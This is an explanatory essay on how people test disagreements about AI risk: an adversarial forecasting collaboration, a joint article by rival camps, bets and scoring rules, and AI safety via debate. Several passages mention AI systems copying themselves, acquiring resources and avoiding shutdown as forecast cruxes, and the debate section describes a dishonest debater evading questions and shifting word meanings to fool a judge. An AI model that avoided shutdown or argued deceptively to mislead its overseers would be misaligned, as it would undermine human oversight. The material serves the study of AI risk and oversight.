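The researchers chose sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, had explained their reasoning well and seemed collaborative. For the concerned group, they wanted people who were likely to put it above 10% and could present their case clearly. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, and then searched more widely.

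"Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, defined as the world economy staying below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

Participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and were paid for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk.

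The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each. The researchers also asked them to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

### How far the forecasts moved

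| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had just come out, and governments were starting to react.

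Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side. The study had no comparison group that made forecasts without talking to opponents, so there is no way to tell how much of even this small change came from the collaboration.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining disagreement. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments, might expect different things in the years up to 2030, might expect different things in the longer term, or might reason differently about many subjects besides AI.

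### Whether the two sides understood each other

Lack of engagement doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. In a final survey, the two groups mostly listed the same best arguments for each side. Both groups knew, for example, that sceptics think it would be very hard to kill everyone, and that concerned people think companies have incentives to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another.

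"Moderate" seems more accurate, because the sceptics' list of the best arguments for concern had an important gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's first argument was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics left it out. Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith's list of premises. Someone who overlooks it may not see why anyone would start from a high probability of catastrophe.

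Listing an opponent's arguments is also easier than passing an ideological Turing test. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but some thought their opponents had misunderstood them.

### Cruxes that resolve by 2030

The groups had different expectations for the years up to 2030, but no single question explained much of the gap. These were some of the most informative ones, with each group's median credence in the event and the median value of information (VOI) as a percentage of its maximum:

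| Event by 2030 | Credence: concerned | Credence: sceptics | VOI: concerned | VOI: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of existential risk from AI | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other, and it lasts at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
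| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |

The two groups would learn most from different events. If most people who had studied the question carefully agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Six questions, including whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment, had no informational value for the median person in either group.

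The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do all three things "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 could expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other that resolved by 2030.

For the median pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael and Blake, the expected reduction was still only about 5%:

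| | Now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. The value of discrimination (VOD) uses a compromise between them of 22.2%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On VOD's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, apparently because they applied that percentage to the gap in points.

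The reduction is small because Blake's estimate would barely change whether or not the evaluators found the abilities. The gap can therefore narrow only if Yael becomes less worried. If the evaluators found nothing by 2030, Yael's estimate would fall by 3.5 points, with 70 years of the forecast still remaining. If they did find the abilities, the gap would widen.

Yael and Blake also don't disagree much about what the evaluators will find. In another pair, Riley gave the finding a 55% chance and Flint gave it 1%. Answering the same question could be expected to remove 23% of their disagreement, so the 5% figure is the middle of a wide range.

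Some concerned participants thought the finding would be bad news because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would find it reassuring that evaluators could detect such abilities in time. This disagreement is much closer to a dispute between alignment researchers than any of Yael and Blake's disagreements were.

Other questions would push the groups further apart. One was whether at least three of the five alignment researchers in the table (Christiano, Soares, Neel Nanda, Ngo and Rohin Shah) had halved their estimates. Learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. The concerned participant in that pair would become slightly more worried if the answer was no, which was more likely, and the sceptic would not change their forecast either way. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question said it would not affect their forecasts.

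### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave a median of 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

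Sceptics' reasons for expecting such a long delay were that some important tasks might still need people, robots might improve more slowly than software, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The sceptics gave that last outcome a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. These were the median probabilities:

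| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to almost 40% because the medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the total.

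The two groups agree less than their totals suggest. They expect the harm to occur centuries apart, so they could still disagree about whether anyone needs to act now. They also have different harms in mind. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in ways that greatly reduced well-being.

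Many sceptics were also worried about AI risk over the longer horizon. One considered even a 1% risk high. Another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Participants disagreed about both how likely rapid economic growth was and what it would mean for existential risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every forecast in the concerned group was higher than every sceptic's. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher existential risk, and eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk. Confirming that the growth had happened would not settle this disagreement, because some expected it to show that powerful AI was controllable and others expected it to show that dangerous AI was coming.

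### Different ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that broader differences in worldview explained much of this. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that a long chain of events would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals went extinct after humans arrived, and thought a long chain of events would have to go right for humanity to survive. One of them called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

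The concerned group also put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments. A commenter on the institute's summary objected that this is a general difference in reasoning only if concerned people also rely on such arguments about other subjects. Otherwise, they might be making an exception for a conclusion they care about. Another commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while people who expect continuity can cite history.

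The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because participants were not asked to reason about unrelated questions. The earlier tournament provides some support for a broader difference, since people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics.

### Weaknesses of the study

The researchers selected participants who disagreed strongly, so the results can't show how often people with more moderate views would change their minds. The sceptics did more than twice as much work as the concerned group and had extra reading and expert sessions. This makes the study a better test of whether arguments for concern persuade sceptics than of whether sceptical arguments persuade the concerned group.

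Open Philanthropy paid for the study, suggested participants, recommended reading for the sceptics and provided one of the visiting experts. The concerned group may therefore represent one network's views better than the whole range of concerned opinion. Under the study's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy's researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Still, this involvement seems unlikely to explain why both sides kept their views.

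The conditional forecasts are less reliable than they appear from the medians alone. One question concerned two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential risk if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, with individual answers in the hour-long exercise ranging from 6% to 90%. Definitions may have contributed to such problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post found several of them confusing and argued that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others because it could require a team of human engineers.

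Participants also seem to have misjudged what would change their minds. Concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but several then lowered those estimates because policymakers were paying more attention.

### Whether the lack of convergence was a failure

Isch and colleagues found that even scientists who run experiments together often keep their views. The participants in the 2023 study had no new data to react to. They met one requirement of Kahneman's protocol by recording what would change their minds, but most of the results will not be available until 2030.

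One commenter on the institute's summary was harsher, writing that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to overcome the usual reasons to distrust long arguments about the future. Concerned researchers may also have more to lose by changing their minds, because their work seems extremely important if they are right. But the superforecasters earned their records on much shorter-term questions, which in one large competition were open for 214 days on average.

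The study did help locate the disagreement. It weakened the idea that the groups disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, and showed that they differed much more about timing and AI's goals than about whether powerful AI would arrive. Others can use these findings even though the participants did not converge. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, described a similar aim for the institute's work in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thought policy debates depend on forecasts that people rarely state, and wanted to make the views of experts and accurate forecasters explicit, even though both might be wrong.

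### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Another group of opponents tried writing down what they agreed on. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write "AI 2027", which described how automated AI research could quickly lead to superintelligence. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would transform society gradually, as electricity did. Both came out in April 2025.

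That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which the others revised until it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement. Much of the dispute is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

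| What they agreed | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology | Whether companies can develop it in the laboratory, or need slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores reveal about real jobs |
| In late 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Whether such flaws will last five to ten years or much longer |
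| Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other forms of control would work on superhuman AI |
| A secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion |

Both camps also supported independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. As in the 2023 study, the camps agreed on some policies despite disagreeing about the long-term future.

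Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks because the authors often said only that something was possible. Two people can agree that AI might fail to book a flight in 2029 even if one puts the chance of failure at 20% and the other at 90%. The article gives few probabilities and doesn't record what the authors believed before they talked, so readers can't tell whether their views converged or were similar all along.

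### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Before the joint article came out, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why people struggle to find a position between the two views. They see each view as a coherent account of how technology affects society, with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence. People who combine parts of both may contradict themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also concluded that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong about the whole framework rather than slightly off.

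The two sides don't agree on what the cruxes are. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was central to the dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They think the main limits on AI's power come from outside the system, such as how long institutions take to adopt it, and that an AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design. By their account, self-improvement could happen without leading to superintelligence, so it isn't a crux for them.

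A similar problem arose over a prediction that should have been easier to discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution had not made human brains as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that better AI can improve human forecasters too. After reading Alexander's reply several times, they still couldn't tell where they disagreed with him. By late 2026, AI forecasters had matched or beaten the best humans on ordinary questions, which counts against the prediction if those humans also had good tools.

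Narayanan and Kapoor preferred moderated conversations to further written replies. They had taken part in eight to ten of these conversations over the previous year, and found that people could ask basic questions more easily when they knew someone would edit the discussion before publication.

New AI capabilities may do little to settle this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly. Data on how fast organisations adopt AI would be a better test, but the two camps disagree even about the current rate of adoption. In their joint article, the two camps said they were still working together on measures that could show in advance which future is coming.

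## Bets and scored forecasts

A measurement that could show which future is coming is more useful if both sides predict its result beforehand. To make a bet or a scored forecast, two people find an event they assign different probabilities to, agree on exactly what would count as the event happening, and write down their probabilities. They then compare those probabilities with the outcome.

### Scoring a forecast

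Alice and Bob could do this with their audit of twenty models. The event might be that the auditors catch at least nine of the ten models with unintended goals and raise at most one false alarm. Alice and Bob also need to decide who judges whether a vague suspicion counts as a catch, and what happens if the auditors never finish. Suppose Alice gives the event a 60% probability and Bob gives it 20%.

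Any odds between those figures look good to both of them. If Alice stakes $40 against Bob's $60, she expects to gain 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40, or $20, and Bob expects to gain the same amount. But the bet reveals only that Alice's probability is above 40% and Bob's is below it. A scoring rule uses the exact figures. The logarithmic rule, which is also the basis of VOI, is

score = log₂(probability given to what actually happened)

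A perfect forecast scores zero, and all others score less.

| | Alice's score | Bob's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditors succeed | −0.74 | −2.32 | 1.58 in Alice's favour |
| The auditors fail | −1.32 | −0.32 | 1.00 in Bob's favour |

The difference in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Success is three times as probable on Alice's view as on Bob's, and failure is twice as probable on Bob's.

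Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. If Alice believes 60% but says 90% to sound confident, her expected score is 0.6 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.1, or −1.42, whereas saying 60% would give her −0.97. Anyone who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet arose from their 2021 argument about takeoff speed. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people who reason like Christiano, and Christiano answered that Yudkowsky should then be willing to bet. They struggled to find a suitable event to bet on because each thought his view fit the present world well.

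In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for school students. Yudkowsky had just heard that forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and he said his own probability was "at least 16%". Christiano raised his from 4% to 8% after looking through ten years of past problems and finding that four correct answers are sometimes enough for gold.

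In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, with only their reputations at stake. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a probability above 16%, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if he won, and then treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

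AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. By then, people trading on the outcome had noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano had used different deadlines. Yudkowsky had said the capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before that summer's contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to use the stricter version because it was more precise. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

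The event was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's:

16% / 8% = 2

An observer undecided between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views should therefore move from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, and the observer would have moved only to 52% in Christiano's favour. An undecided observer would need to see five independent wins in a row at two to one to go above 95%. Christiano said he would have preferred a larger set of bets.

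Even a ratio of two to one may be too high, because it assumes that each man's forecast followed from his theory. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so he had no trend to extrapolate, and his main claim was about progress in crowded fields. He originally suggested giving Yudkowsky's views twice the weight if Yudkowsky won. After a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, Christiano agreed that this would be an unreasonable rule.

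Christiano and Yudkowsky also both considered the event unlikely. One commenter gave it 30%, and an early trader found the prediction market at 58% and bet it down to 40%. Comparing only Christiano with Yudkowsky would show which of them was less surprised, but not that other people had made better forecasts than either.

Christiano recorded in advance how an AI winning a gold medal would change his forecasts. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Given an 8% chance of that second increase, the equation for conditional forecasts implies that he should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only to about 28% if no AI had won.

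He gave a 4% chance that an AI would be able to solve the hardest problem, and added that he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve it. In 2025, AI systems did reach the gold standard that way, solving five problems and failing on the sixth. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for the hardest problem, so it cannot be used to score their forecasts against each other.

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet with Michael Vassar, in which the two sides named a judge beforehand in case they disagreed about the result. Vassar asked how winning such a bet could get people to update their beliefs. Christiano's approach is a partial answer, since others can at least compare his later views with what he said he would conclude.

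### A bet they never made

In the same 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky suggested using the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as a test. He thought an AI might well prove it before AI had much effect on the economy, and asked whether Christiano would count that as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave 40% to 65% for a proof before the end of the world, depending on how soon the end came. Christiano later said that a proof would not surprise him much, and they moved on.

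On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. World growth was far below 7% when the proof was announced.

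The proof came before the economic boom, as Yudkowsky had thought it might. But the two men had given probabilities for different events, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. They also hadn't said whether a proof by a mathematician working with an AI would count as automated.

People can also dispute what the proof means. In 2021 Yudkowsky worried that machine learning might solve the Riemann hypothesis while it was still far from AGI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him after the proof calling it the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He argued that the methods should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Yudkowsky may have good reasons for giving the proof more weight now, but unlike Christiano with the Olympiad, he did not commit to an update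 beforehand.

### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced far more forecasts than any bet between two people. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred. Three of them are scores that language models reached on standard tests:

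| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because language models improving faster than expected could explain all of them. If it does, the combined evidence is worth little more than a single result with a ratio between two and four. If the results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, enough to move an undecided observer above 98% in the experts' favour.

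The experts' advantage may also come partly from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress. The same tendency made them less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

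The two groups were nearly equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the medians still did not clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

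The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore give no reason to believe the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk over the experts' high ones, or the reverse, even though the experts made better forecasts about AI. The test is incomplete, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

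More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The ratio will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he hasn't.

### Cruxes due by 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of the cruxes from their 2023 adversarial collaboration to resolve in 2030. AI has advanced so quickly since then that some may seem to have been settled early, but their exact wording makes this hard. This was the position of five of them in December 2026:

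| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | A finding that covers all three abilities "in the wild"; a model's escape from one test would not be enough |
| Do AI-assisted cyberattacks become common and deadly? | A final list of the ten costliest attacks before 2030, so it must wait |
| Do two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year? | A war declared by December 2025 could have settled it by now, but there was none |
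| Does US economic growth average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030? | Growth figures for the whole period, so it must wait |
| Do three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | New estimates of existential risk from those researchers |

The wording of the cyberattack question matters because the Forecasting Research Institute also required a breach that killed or injured at least a hundred people. A wave of costly AI-assisted attacks that hurt nobody would not count. Similarly, Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers, but his November 2026 forecast was about when superintelligence could exist, so it does not show whether he has halved his estimate of existential risk.

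Two judges could also read the evaluators' finding differently. One might count an AI as able to avoid shutdown if it could keep spare copies on several commercial cloud services, while the other might require it to break into secure computing centres and hide there. The first could then answer yes and the second no.

Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline can also bias the scoring. They can resolve yes at any time, but usually can't resolve no until the deadline passes. Scoring only the questions that resolved early would therefore mean scoring mostly yeses, which would overrate whoever had given the higher probabilities. The fair comparison has to wait until 2030. Even then, Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust the more accurate side about 2100, and the tournament's results so far are a reason for caution.

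### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Some forecasts can be scored only if someone runs an experiment, and AI may change before the experiment ends. METR tested early-2025 AI tools with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

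The trial settled a question that the programmers themselves had misjudged, but only for those tools and that kind of work. The follow-up with late-2025 tools failed because programmers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. A randomised trial of a tool needs people willing to do some of the work without it, and they become harder to find as the tool improves.

The missing tasks can also bias the result. Suppose every task takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for half of the tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If programmers withhold all the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, it will show no saving.

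Someone who bets on such a trial and correctly predicts that AI will become very useful could still lose the bet, or have it cancelled, because AI has become too useful to test. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on a second measure, or on what to do if the study fails.

### Shared predictions and unpayable bets

A more basic problem for bets is that rival theories of AI often predict the same near future. Yudkowsky could name events that would suggest Christiano's view was right, such as companies spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. But these might not happen until very late, and Yudkowsky had no way to win a bet on them. The two also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

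Christiano and Yudkowsky's most promising idea for a bet was about clever new methods, which Christiano expected to produce smaller gains as a field became more crowded. He said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind matched another leading laboratory's translation system the following year with a tenth of the computing power. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish the data needed to check such a claim for expensive models. Christiano held that if they agreed about everything observable before AGI, neither could say that the evidence already refuted the other's view.

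Someone who bets on catastrophe also can't collect if they win. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky once catastrophe looked close, for instance if the world economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that paying out just before the end was unsatisfying.

The sceptic can instead pay first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If both could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 over those 13 years. The deal is good for Caplan if he thinks the chance of repayment is above 129/200, or about 65%, and good for Yudkowsky if he thinks it is lower. But the deal also works as a loan, so either man might accept it for reasons unrelated to AI.

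Long bets also tie up money. The trader who bet the Olympiad market down to 40% thought the price was far too high, but noted that the money would probably be locked up for years. If traders don't think correcting a wrong price is worth the wait, the market price for a distant event is a less reliable measure of what informed people believe.

Scored forecasts don't require money, but someone has to be alive to score them. If a forecaster gives human extinction a 50% chance by 2030, the forecast can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, and then the forecaster loses points.

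## Debate between AI systems before a judge

Researchers designed debate between AI systems to give developers a verdict on each answer while they train an AI on questions that people cannot check. Bets and scored forecasts require waiting for events to show who was right, and developers can rarely wait during training.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems criticize each other's arguments until the point in dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. The method is meant for tasks that people can't supervise by demonstrating the task or judging the result. People can demonstrate easy tasks, and they can judge a backflip in a simulated robot's body although nobody could demonstrate it. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for people to notice. Another AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism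 might be flawed too, and so might the reply, so the debate may need several rounds.

The game has five rules:

1. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true, useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one system's gain is the other's loss.

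Developers would train a model by having copies of it play this game many times and rewarding the winner. Once trained, the model can answer questions without debating.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings but not others.

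"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead, she would have lost by conceding that Bali is better than Alaska. A debater who changes their mind loses, although doing so is a good sign in a dialogue between researchers. The judge sees only one line of argument rather than a comparison of all the destinations, which is enough only if both debaters chose the strongest replies available.

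### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

A debate can settle a large question by repeatedly splitting it and following the part in dispute. Suppose Alice claims that there are 12 prime numbers from 1 to 32, when there are really 11. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

- 1–32: Alice says 12 (truth: 11)
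  - 1–16: Alice says 6 (truth: 6)
  - **17–32: Alice says 6 (truth: 5)**
    - 17–24: Alice says 3 (truth: 3)
    - **25–32: Alice says 3 (truth: 2)**
      - **25–28: Alice says 1 (truth: 0)**
        - 25–26: Alice says 0 (truth: 0)
        - **27–28: Alice says 1 (truth: 0)**
          - **27: Alice says it is prime**
          - 28: Alice says it is not prime
      - 29–32: Alice says 2 (truth: 2)

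At each level, the judge only has to check that Alice's two figures add up to the one above. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must also be wrong. At the end, the judge divides 27 by 3, and Alice loses. If she had said 11 at the start and answered truthfully throughout, Bob could not have won. Five splits are enough for 32 numbers, and twenty for a million.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a fast program, H. By itself, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a single adviser gives it a solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, a class called NP. With two debaters and one statement each, Alice can win if

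there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(question, x, y) = yes

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. Examples include counting primes and working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

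This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Real AI systems can't do that.

### Trials with human debaters

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debate trials they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people in all the roles. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and another defended a wrong one. A typical puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

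Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions, pretend not to understand them and steer the exchange away from weak points. The revised rules therefore required both debaters to support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's. The debaters then debated one of the disputed objections in the same way, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest claim.

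Short claims made it easier to exploit ambiguity. In a simple example, the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If this range includes 5, it contains two primes, but the debater has already counted 5 elsewhere. If it doesn't, it contains only one, 7. The debater can choose whichever meaning helps defend the part of the argument being challenged.

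To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim has since been attacked, so it can't adjust its definition to fit. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team approximated cross-examination by going back to an earlier round when an answer seemed to have shifted, fixing its meaning and replaying the debate from there.

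By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on further trials, they had changed the rules in several ways:

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater evades questions | Debaters make short claims and objections, and the last round decides the winner |
| A debater shifts the meaning of a word | Opponents can cross-examine earlier copies |
| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
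| A debater keeps returning to the same point | Choosing the next point costs some of the debater's score |
| An overconfident claim beats an accurate one | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, and not simply for winning |

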